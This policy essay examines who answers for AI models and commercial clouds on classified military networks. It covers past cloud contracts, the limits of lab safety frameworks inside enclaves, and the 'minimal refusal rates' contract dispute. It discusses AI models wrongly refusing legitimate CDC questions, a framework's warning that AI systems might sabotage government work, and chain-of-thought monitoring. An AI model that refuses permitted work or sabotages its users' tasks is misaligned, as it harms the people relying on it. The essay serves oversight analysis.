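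Elected officials therefore need someone to check what the agencies tell them. Representative Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". The argument applies equally to a military department that investigates its own strikes and decides whether to publish the results.

Independent reviewers can check classified AI systems without publishing secrets or giving a private firm a veto. GAO and the inspectors general have handled classified material for decades. Congress could have one of them borrow model testers from CAISI, examine a few systems inside the enclaves each year and send the full results to the committees. A short public version could state how many systems the team tested, how many met the Pentagon's own accuracy standards and whether anyone refused the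 team access. The committees and the president would still decide what to do about a model that failed.

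## What do earlier cloud deals and other governments show?

Commercial technology reached secret networks long before language models did. Amazon has run a top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014, and Microsoft maintains cloud systems for the Pentagon. Reporters, auditors and courts have described in detail how some of these arrangements went wrong, so these cases are better evidence about blame than most public information about classified AI.

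### Amazon's cloud inside the CIA

In 2012 the CIA invited companies to bid for a cloud that all the intelligence agencies could share. The winner would install a copy of its public cloud on government premises and operate it there, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling on IBM's complaint about the award. The CIA put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, but chose Amazon because officials thought its technology was much better.

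Amazon owned the hardware, and its engineers maintained it behind the intelligence agencies' firewall. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) reported that the CIA could adopt new features as Amazon introduced them, and that Amazon had made more than 200 improvements the year before. A former intelligence official said the agencies could have built a data centre themselves but "needed to buy innovation". Hegseth demanded new AI models within 30 days of release for much the same reason.

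The contract divided responsibility by layer. If an agency rented basic computing power, Amazon was responsible for the network, storage and servers, and the agency was responsible for everything that ran on them, from the operating system up. If it rented a fuller platform, the agency was responsible only for its own applications and data.

The CIA's terms originally required the contractor to certify that it would keep any software it provided free of viruses. During the final negotiations, Amazon proposed limiting this duty to software it had developed itself, although its bid also included other companies' products and open-source programs. The CIA agreed without realising what it had given up. The contracting officer later testified that the agency would have objected if it had looked more closely. According to the CIA, the new wording also dropped a requirement to tell the contracting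 officer immediately about malicious code.

GAO recommended reopening the competition, but Amazon sued and won. Judge Thomas Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, agreed with the CIA that its other security requirements made the virus clause redundant, and found that IBM had never had a chance of winning. He may well have been right about the clause, but a customer as careful as the CIA still gave up a supplier's promise by accident, and the public knows about it only because IBM complained. Competitors have fewer ways to challenge the labs' other transaction agreements, so a similar mistake in one could easily stay hidden.

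The CIA later stopped relying on one supplier, as the Pentagon has since done with AI. In 2020 it chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for work over 15 years, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). By June 2025 the intelligence agencies were using a chatbot in their secret and top-secret clouds. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, called it "a gamechanger", according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025).

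AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that cleared American citizens support its top-secret cloud around the clock and that the cloud is completely isolated from other networks. A supplier can therefore keep running and updating its product inside an isolated network if its contract allows it and its staff have clearances. Anthropic could not see or change Claude Gov because of how the parties had arranged the deployment. But the government would have to trust a lab's staff with much more than a cloud provider's, because a lab usually needs to see prompts and answers to find out why its model went wrong. A data-centre engineer can replace a failed disk without reading what is on it.

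### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had been helping maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the Pentagon allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle. Pentagon officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud, but the company thought this would cost too much.

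Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", Americans who had security clearances. An engineer took a support request, met an escort on a video call and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the Pentagon's system. One staffing company advertised the escort job starting at $18 an hour. It required a clearance but only preferred technical skills. That company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with staff in China.

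Many escorts could not judge the commands they were entering. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if someone gave a malicious program a harmless name such as "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Another former employee pointed to the escorts' training and to logs that might reveal a problem afterwards. ProPublica did not establish that any engineers had attacked the Pentagon.

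The approval process missed all this even though Microsoft had described escorts in its paperwork. About two-thirds of the way through, its 125-page security plan from February 2025 explained that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention that these people could be foreigners working in China, or that the escorts could come from a staffing company, so even an official who read all of it would have missed the main risk.

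Microsoft paid the outside assessor, Kratos, that was supposed to check whether it met the government's requirements. Microsoft told ProPublica it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former official compared the system to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos strongly denied that clients could buy a favourable result. DISA then accepted the plan, but when the story broke, its spokesperson struggled to find anyone there who knew about escorts.

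John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, said, "I probably should have known about this." He later called it a case of not asking the supplier "the perfect question". That account is too generous to Microsoft. The company knew the Pentagon was worried about foreign staff because Pentagon officials had asked who would be working "behind the curtain".

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems that July. In August Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. The Pentagon did not publish the letter. According to ProPublica, such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.

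The rules changed more than the company's fortunes did. In September the Pentagon banned cloud companies from using staff from adversarial countries on its systems and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they give others access to, ProPublica reported. The companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted in each session and record the commands. Congress added a ban in December's defence policy act. ProPublica describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a guide for contractors, says it covers those countries' citizens.

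Even before the qualification rule, federal guidance recommended technically qualified escorts for maintenance workers visiting restricted offices. Microsoft's arrangement for online work did not reliably meet that standard.

Officials have also approved products knowing that they lacked important information about them. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products even though federal reviewers had complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for its security.

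Either problem could recur when an official approves a language model. A lab might truthfully say its model "underwent safety testing" without adding that the tests covered only English, or the official might notice the gap and approve the model anyway because commanders were waiting for it. The escorts also show that a clearance is a poor qualification for supervising software. The cleared researchers OpenAI says it keeps involved in its deployment should understand the model much better than the escorts understood Microsoft's code, but they work for the supplier.

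### The 2023 email theft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud. According to IT Brew (2024), the breach affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. CIO Dive reported that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in.

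The State Department noticed the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff spotted suspicious activity on 15 June, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, because the department had bought a premium licence that included detailed records of who had opened which emails, and had written its own alert to search them. Microsoft ran the service and generated the records, but customers with cheaper licences did not receive them. After the intrusion, the company agreed to give more customers such logs at no extra charge.

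The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion and concluded that it "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The Board criticised Microsoft for relying on a customer to discover the loss of such an important key. When the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

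This was about as thorough as public accountability for a cloud failure has been. The Board could not compel Microsoft to testify, but the company cooperated, and its customers got a frank account of what went wrong. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

For a model like Claude Gov, the government holds the logs and the supplier has none. The email case suggests that this can work, since the State Department, with good records and a well-designed alert, caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. But the department then told Microsoft, which could look for the same intruders in other customers' mailboxes. If the Pentagon discovered a flaw in a model and kept it secret, the supplier couldn't use that discovery to protect the model's other users.

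### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft shut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the decision to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

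Smith said Microsoft did not look at the Israeli defence ministry's content during its review. Investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages (Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*). They found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's story, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services (Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*).

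So a supplier can find a breach of its terms without reading a customer's secrets. But Microsoft learned what to look for from the journalists' sources, and it acted only after the story appeared, even though it already had the business records.

The decision came seven weeks after the article. *The Guardian*'s follow-up, reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft enforced its own rule against mass surveillance, but this probably did not stop the surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups called on Microsoft to suspend any other business that was contributing to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

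Microsoft could act because it ran the servers and had kept the right to withdraw its services. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Five months later the Pentagon punished Anthropic for taking a similar position, although Anthropic had only refused a contract term and had not switched anything off. Microsoft had the advantage of withdrawing services from a foreign government rather than its own.

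### The Nimbus contract

Israel reportedly made sure that Google and Amazon could not do what Microsoft did. The two companies supply Project Nimbus, a cloud for Israel's government and security services, under a contract with an initial term of seven years. *The Guardian* obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to *The Wire*'s account, the contract bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

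The contract also reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel secretly, through coded payments, if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. The payments would identify the court's country. The Jerusalem Post reported that if the law barred the companies from identifying the country even this way, they would have to pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations.

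A Google spokesperson had earlier said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work was not aimed at classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). The statement about terms of service could be true even if the contract is as reported, because a customer can agree to a policy while another clause takes away the supplier's remedy for a breach, leaving the supplier little ability to enforce the policy.

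If the reports are accurate, Nimbus restricts suppliers more than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause does. A lab that accepts the Pentagon's clause can still object that a particular use is illegal, and might have a right to terminate. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon apparently gave up the power to suspend service over a breach of their own terms. According to a second-hand summary of *The Guardian*'s investigation on the website Breached.company, Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's demands.

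### Britain, Australia and France

In September 2025 Google won a £400 million contract to build a cloud for the UK Ministry of Defence. *UK announces £400m Google Cloud classified info contract* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that the partnership would help Britain share classified information with the United States. *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025) reported that Google planned to hire a specialist British team to manage the technology. The cloud is "air-gapped" (not connected to the internet), so somebody has to carry updates in. The public announcements do not identify who decides whether to install them.

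Google Cloud (2025) promised that the data would stay on British territory under the Ministry of Defence's "direct control". The only limit it mentioned was that Google was supporting the project in line with JSP 936, the ministry's own rules for AI. The only published restrictions were therefore ones that the ministry had written and could change.

NATO's communications agency bought the same Google product in November 2025 for a training and analysis centre. An "all lawful uses" clause would be awkward there, because the alliance's 32 members do not all have the same laws on surveillance or weapons.

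In July 2024, Australia chose Amazon to build a top-secret cloud in partnership with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spying and cyber-security agency. The cloud will cost at least A$2 billion over a decade and serve ten intelligence agencies and the defence department. Amazon planned for a local subsidiary to operate the cloud's three sites, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS to build $1.3B top-secret cloud for Australia’s government* (2024).

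At the launch, the defence minister, Richard Marles, said that the Australian government and Amazon's Australian subsidiary would both know and manage where the data was at all times (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Parliament House, Canberra*, 2024). Sharing management leaves open which of the two would answer for a failure, though it may be good for security. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence* presents the cloud as sovereign, but the subsidiary will presumably still depend on its American parent for new software. Neither the government nor the company announced any limits on what the agencies may do with the cloud.

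The French deal concerns AI models themselves. The armed forces ministry signed a preliminary agreement with the French lab Mistral in 2025, then a three-year framework contract in December, which Army Recognition describes. The contract lets the armed forces and related bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the contract, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

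In a statement quoted by Marchandon, Mistral says its products will run "on France's own infrastructure, ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", and that it will fine-tune the models. France therefore owns the machines, but Mistral changes the models that run on them. Putting one agency, AMIAD, in charge gives a minister or a member of parliament an obvious place to take complaints, which the American arrangements lack. But AMIAD's job is also to get AI into military use, so it has a reason to play down problems. France has not published any limits on use, or explained whether AMIAD must tell Mistral when a model fails.

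"Sovereignty" in these deals mostly means protection from foreign control. A French officer can be confident that no company in California will switch off the model, but not know who is responsible for checking its answers.

### What carries over to AI models

The security lessons apply to AI almost unchanged. Engineers have to maintain the servers that hold model weights, and one who can get a harmful program past an escort might also copy or replace the weights. The Pentagon's new rules on qualified escorts and detailed logs therefore help protect models too.

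Dividing responsibility by layer works less well for language models than for storage. Suppose an agency rents a model as part of a cloud platform and gets a wrong fuel figure. Under a division like the one in the CIA's contract, the supplier answers for the platform and the agency for its data and applications. But the mistake might come from the model, from an ambiguous document the agency supplied, or from the way the two interacted. An engineer can check storage by comparing the file that came out with the one that went in, but someone who knows the subject has to judge a model's summary because there is no original it should match exactly.

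Frequent updates are also less welcome for AI models than for cloud storage. An improvement to a storage service should leave every file unchanged, so the CIA had good reason to welcome 200 a year. But a new model can answer the same questions differently, even if it is better on average. With 200 new versions a year, the Pentagon would receive one roughly every two days, too often to test each one properly.

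Microsoft's way of finding a breach might not work at all for an AI model. Years of recorded phone calls take up a conspicuous amount of storage, but a model could be misused without a noticeable rise in usage. For example, an organisation might send a model two million prompts a day, averaging 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. If one of its offices used 20,000 tokens per person to profile 10,000 people, it would use 200 million tokens, a tenth of one day's traffic. Spread over a month, that would add about a third of one per cent to the bill, too little for an accountant to notice.

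Changing suppliers is also harder for an AI model than for data storage. Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its recordings, because the copied files were identical to the originals. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, even though officials had fast-tracked the move, according to Vincent. A lab that threatens to leave therefore has more leverage than a company that only stores data, at least until its customer has installed and tested another model.

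## Do the lab's safety policies survive inside the enclave?

Microsoft could enforce its rule against mass surveillance because it ran the servers that Unit 8200 was using. The AI labs have also published long safety rules, but wrote most of them for models they would run themselves.

Besides its usage policy, a lab usually has a frontier safety framework, which explains how it tests its most capable models for extreme dangers, such as useful help with a biological weapon, and how it guards against them. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers catastrophic risks and leaves most other harms to the usage policy. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the framework without preventing a military office from using Claude to profile thousands of Americans.

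The rules also change much faster than a model in an enclave. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, so a copy of Claude delivered in March stayed the same through four revisions. Unless the contract specifies which version of the framework applies, the lab and the Pentagon could disagree about it.

### Which promises cover a government's version?

Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every "publicly deployed" model, plus any model used internally that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Claude Gov fits neither description well, because the public cannot use it and its users work outside Anthropic. The company may add other models voluntarily.

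The same framework warns that an AI system with access to sensitive assets might sabotage important work, and that this risk could eventually apply to systems "deployed within government". The Pentagon signed its 2025 deals with the labs partly to get AI agents, so Anthropic has good reason to extend the reports to any models it still supplies to the government.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a wider scope, covering every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, which should include one for the Pentagon. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, while keeping the first framework as the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). The new framework has sections on reporting about models and on telling outsiders about incidents. But the European law exempts purely military uses, so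 it does not require OpenAI to apply those sections in an enclave.

OpenAI's main framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

The September 2025 version of Google's framework called for a safety review before external launches of models that had reached its danger thresholds. Delivering Gemini to a classified network is external, but Google might not call it a launch. xAI's August 2025 framework suggested that the company could offer the full functionality of a future Grok only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies, which would give the government the version with the fewest restrictions.

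California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. A large developer must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so supplying a new or substantially modified model to the Pentagon appears to count. The lab would then have to publish a report on that model unless a federal contract conflicted with the law, though it could redact details for national security.

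The table shows how seven common commitments fare in an enclave. It relies mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose arrangements are the best documented.

| Commitment | Does it cover a government version? | Can the lab keep it in an enclave? | Who could tell if it lapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | OpenAI's does. Anthropic's required reports may not | Yes, because the lab can test its own copy before delivery | The lab's staff, and government testers if the lab submits the model |
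| Keep the weights secure | Yes, at least for the lab's own copies | Not alone, because the host and the government guard the delivered copy | The host and the government |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, though the lab may loosen the limits | Yes, unless somebody else fine-tunes the model | Anyone who can test the installed copy |
| Monitor for misuse | Yes, but a contract can change how | Anthropic could not for Claude Gov. OpenAI says it can | The government, if somebody checks the logs |
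| Ban certain uses | Yes, as far as the contract keeps the ban | Only by contract for Claude Gov. OpenAI says its filters help | The government. The lab may never learn of a breach |
| Publish test results | OpenAI's does for major deployments. Anthropic's covers public models | Partly, because some results may be classified | Anyone who knows the model exists |
| Pause or withdraw a model | Only in limited circumstances | It can stop new deliveries but cannot recall a copy it has handed over | The government. Outsiders might not notice a secret delivery |

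### Tests, weights and monitoring

Tests for dangerous capabilities survive best because the lab finishes them before it delivers the model. Officials should also be able to learn a good deal about a government version from the results for the public model it was built from. If the public model contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but refuses to give it, a version that refuses less still contains that information and may be more likely to reveal it. A lab therefore needs to test the refusals again after loosening them, even if it doesn't repeat the capability tests.

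A lab's safety framework can conflict with its customer's mission in cyber operations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards. Those safeguards make sense against criminals, but they block help that a military hacking unit might want. OpenAI has worked for US Cyber Command, so this conflict could easily arise. The company has not explained publicly how it would resolve the conflict.

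The weights may be safer from outside hackers on a classified network than at the lab, since the network has no internet connection and its staff have clearances. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop. It reasoned that few of its employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons would more likely trick the public version into giving it. In an enclave, the host's administrators are best placed to copy the weights, and Anthropic neither hires nor supervises them.

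Monitoring is harder to keep inside the enclave. In 2024 Anthropic planned to adjust its models' safeguards for some customers after judging how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was (Anthropic, 2026). That year's framework still required access controls and monitoring for deployments to trusted users. The Pentagon could plausibly qualify as a trusted user, but Anthropic couldn't monitor the use of Claude Gov. Any remaining protection depended on the government monitoring its own staff.

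OpenAI's arrangement may preserve more of this commitment, though with drawbacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If OpenAI ran the same checks in a secret data centre with a fixed number of chips, the centre could handle about a sixth fewer requests. Commanders short of computing power would have a reason to object, and the notes might contain secrets.

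OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's defences. In its February account of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI promised a safety stack, but not that every new protection would reach the classified version.

### Publishing results and pausing

A missing safety report is the easiest failure for the public to notice. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude Gov mentioned safety testing but gave no results, so readers could not tell how much the looser refusals had changed the model's behaviour.

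Anthropic's framework allows it to redact Risk Reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, but it must disclose that it has made each redaction. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, which is a useful check when the redactions cover ordinary trade secrets. The check works badly for classified information, since Anthropic could not lawfully show it to employees without clearances. The company would have to leave that information out of the report or keep it in a separate classified document that few of its safety staff could read.

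Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the framework. If a government contract would leave Anthropic unable to keep one of its promises, the officer should object before the company signs.

Anthropic's promise to pause has become weaker everywhere. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic replaced the framework containing that commitment on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, though the two events may be unrelated. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

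Under the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risks are contained. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases. Even a full pause would not affect the copies already delivered.

### Exceptions for governments

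A looser government version does not necessarily break a lab's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's limits and the available safeguards are adequate, but the policy does not require anyone outside the company to review that judgement.

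OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies banned national security and intelligence work unless OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. The company had dropped its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance that violates international norms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans weapons targeting, tracking people without their consent and "battlefield management". Without exceptions, these bans would rule out much military work, including a good part of what Maven does.

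Anthropic allowed more exceptions over time. In 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contract terms that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including finding covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military action. The company kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic did not reduce its list of banned uses to the two red lines until the talks over GenAI.mil.

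Critics can fairly say that a lab's limits appear to move when an important customer asks. Anthropic can reply that it agreed to uses it had come to think acceptable, and that it accepted the loss of its government business to keep the last two bans. Both points are sound, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans.

A lab also has difficulty updating its rules when it cannot see how people use the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company drew on new patterns of misuse it had observed over the past year, including in surveillance and weapons development, but those observations could not have included prompts from a classified network.

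Some of the new rules also make little sense on an isolated network. For example, if Claude controls dangerous equipment, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Equipment on such a network may never have had that connection, so the contract would have to name a different trigger, such as losing contact with the local copy of the model.

A contract can let a lab ask about a customer's compliance with its policies even when the lab can't monitor how its model is used. Anthropic's terms for federal orders through a reseller require customers and their users to follow its Usage Policy, and its commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance. A lab could put the same duty to cooperate in a classified contract, although an official might refuse to answer on security grounds.

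OpenAI says its safety stack protects its limits better than usage policies do. This is partly right about Claude Gov, because its monitoring tool could not block anything. But Claude Gov also had Anthropic's safety training, so it did not rely on its usage policy alone. How much better OpenAI's approach is depends on what its filters block and whether the Pentagon can have them changed, and OpenAI has not published either.

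### Why would an agency want fewer refusals?

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court record does not describe the prompts or show whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a filter around it. A likely explanation is that scientists who study dangerous germs ask questions that resemble those of someone planning an attack.

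A small error rate that ordinary users would hardly notice can become a serious nuisance for such an agency. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one in 50 harmless questions about dangerous germs. If one in 1,000 of an ordinary user's questions is about such germs, the user gets a wrongful refusal about once in 50,000 questions. If half of a CDC scientist's questions are about them, the scientist gets one about every 100 questions, and the safeguard would seem badly designed.

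During the later negotiations, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the issue was "almost resolved". The government's lawyers still cited the case repeatedly in arguing that the company was a security risk. Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it disliked Anthropic's fix.

The case supports the Pentagon's wish for a model that refuses less, but not for one with no limits. The CDC needs a model that will discuss anthrax, but it doesn't need one that will help spread it. Anthropic now lets users in the life sciences and cybersecurity apply for adjusted safeguards, and its framework allows trusted users some exemptions from its filters. Such exemptions address the CDC's problem more precisely than a general instruction to refuse less.

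### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

During The Intercept's public records lawsuit, Pentagon lawyers gave the outlet an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype contract with the Pentagon, numbered P00003. One deliverable was "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The contract defined these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", but it did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

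The Intercept had reason to think this was the signed text. It had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the refusal clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed and executed version.

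Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, then suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation of how the Pentagon had released it by mistake, then stopped answering questions. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

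OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans denied that the company had ever agreed to language requiring minimal refusal rates. By his account, the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss made a narrower statement, that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if an earlier contract had contained it.

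The 27 February amendment for classified networks does not show whether the lab's safety policies still apply there, because the government redacted all the text under the heading about Mission Models.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators exchange drafts and records officers make mistakes. A false denial would also be risky for the company while the government was promising to release the correct document. On the other side are the lawyer's first answer and the absence of any draft marking. Until the government produces the signed version, outsiders can't be sure whether OpenAI accepted the clause. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but this does not affect what the released document contains.)

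Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model, which is the more important point. OpenAI's denial concerns the wording, not how its models behave. The company could have rejected the clause and still trained a model to refuse less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models would rule out only the most extreme version.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. That may be too strong, because the phrase could also describe a model that no longer makes mistaken refusals like those at the CDC. But its vagueness is a problem, because a refusal rate doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

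For example, suppose users send a model a million prompts, of which 1,000 are prohibited. The model wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate prompts and correctly refuses 95% of the prohibited ones, for a total of 10,940 refusals. The lab then retrains it, and it refuses only 40% of the prohibited prompts but still 1% of the legitimate ones. Total refusals fall to 10,390. The overall refusal rate drops only from 1.09% to 1.04%, which looks like a slight improvement under a "minimal refusal" clause, but the model answers 550 more prohibited prompts. A better contract would set separate refusal targets for legitimate and prohibited prompts, and have someone test both.

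### Who should set the limits?

Amodei argues that labs should keep some limits because they know how their models fail. This argument is most persuasive about things people can measure, such as whether Claude can distinguish a soldier from a farmer reliably enough to control a weapon, or whether it collects more information about Americans than a user asked for. The engineers who trained and tested Claude have useful evidence on such questions.

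But a lab's knowledge has gaps. Anthropic, for example, could not see the mistakes Claude Gov made on secret networks. A lab also wants to sell its model and protect its reputation, which may lead it to relax a useful limit or keep an unnecessary one.

Voters and their representatives should decide how much a government watches its citizens. Engineers have no special knowledge of that question, and the Pentagon is right that no company should have the last word on it. But the democratic argument is weaker when a single official sets the rule. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause in a memo, without a vote in Congress, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A limit that Congress has debated and passed deserves more deference than one a secretary can change alone.

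Khlaaf distrusts both the labs and the military customers who want fewer refusals. She told The Intercept it was worrying that companies could make decisions in warfare that are the duty of states, including which guardrails to put on a state's use of AI. The AI Now Institute highlights her view that letting labs judge life-or-death risks is a "subversion of democratic processes", and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objections to weak safeguards and to corporate control are compatible if someone other than the lab or its military customer checks the model.

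The three positions conflict less if each party does what it is suited to do. Congress could decide which uses to allow, the lab could disclose its model's known failures, and independent testers could check the lab's figures before the military relied on them. Suppose a lab reports that its model misidentifies three vehicles in 100. If testers run 1,000 trials and find 31 errors, the lab's figure is about right, and an official who uses the model has to justify accepting that risk. If they find 150, neither the lab nor the official should be able to rely on the original figure.

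Anthropic's framework provides for a limited outside check. An outside reviewer can receive a fuller copy of a Risk Report and publish an opinion on its reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. The company must arrange this when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. But Anthropic may withhold anything it cannot legally share. A reviewer without a clearance could therefore learn almost nothing about how the government version of Claude behaves on a classified network, even if they could judge the public version in some detail.
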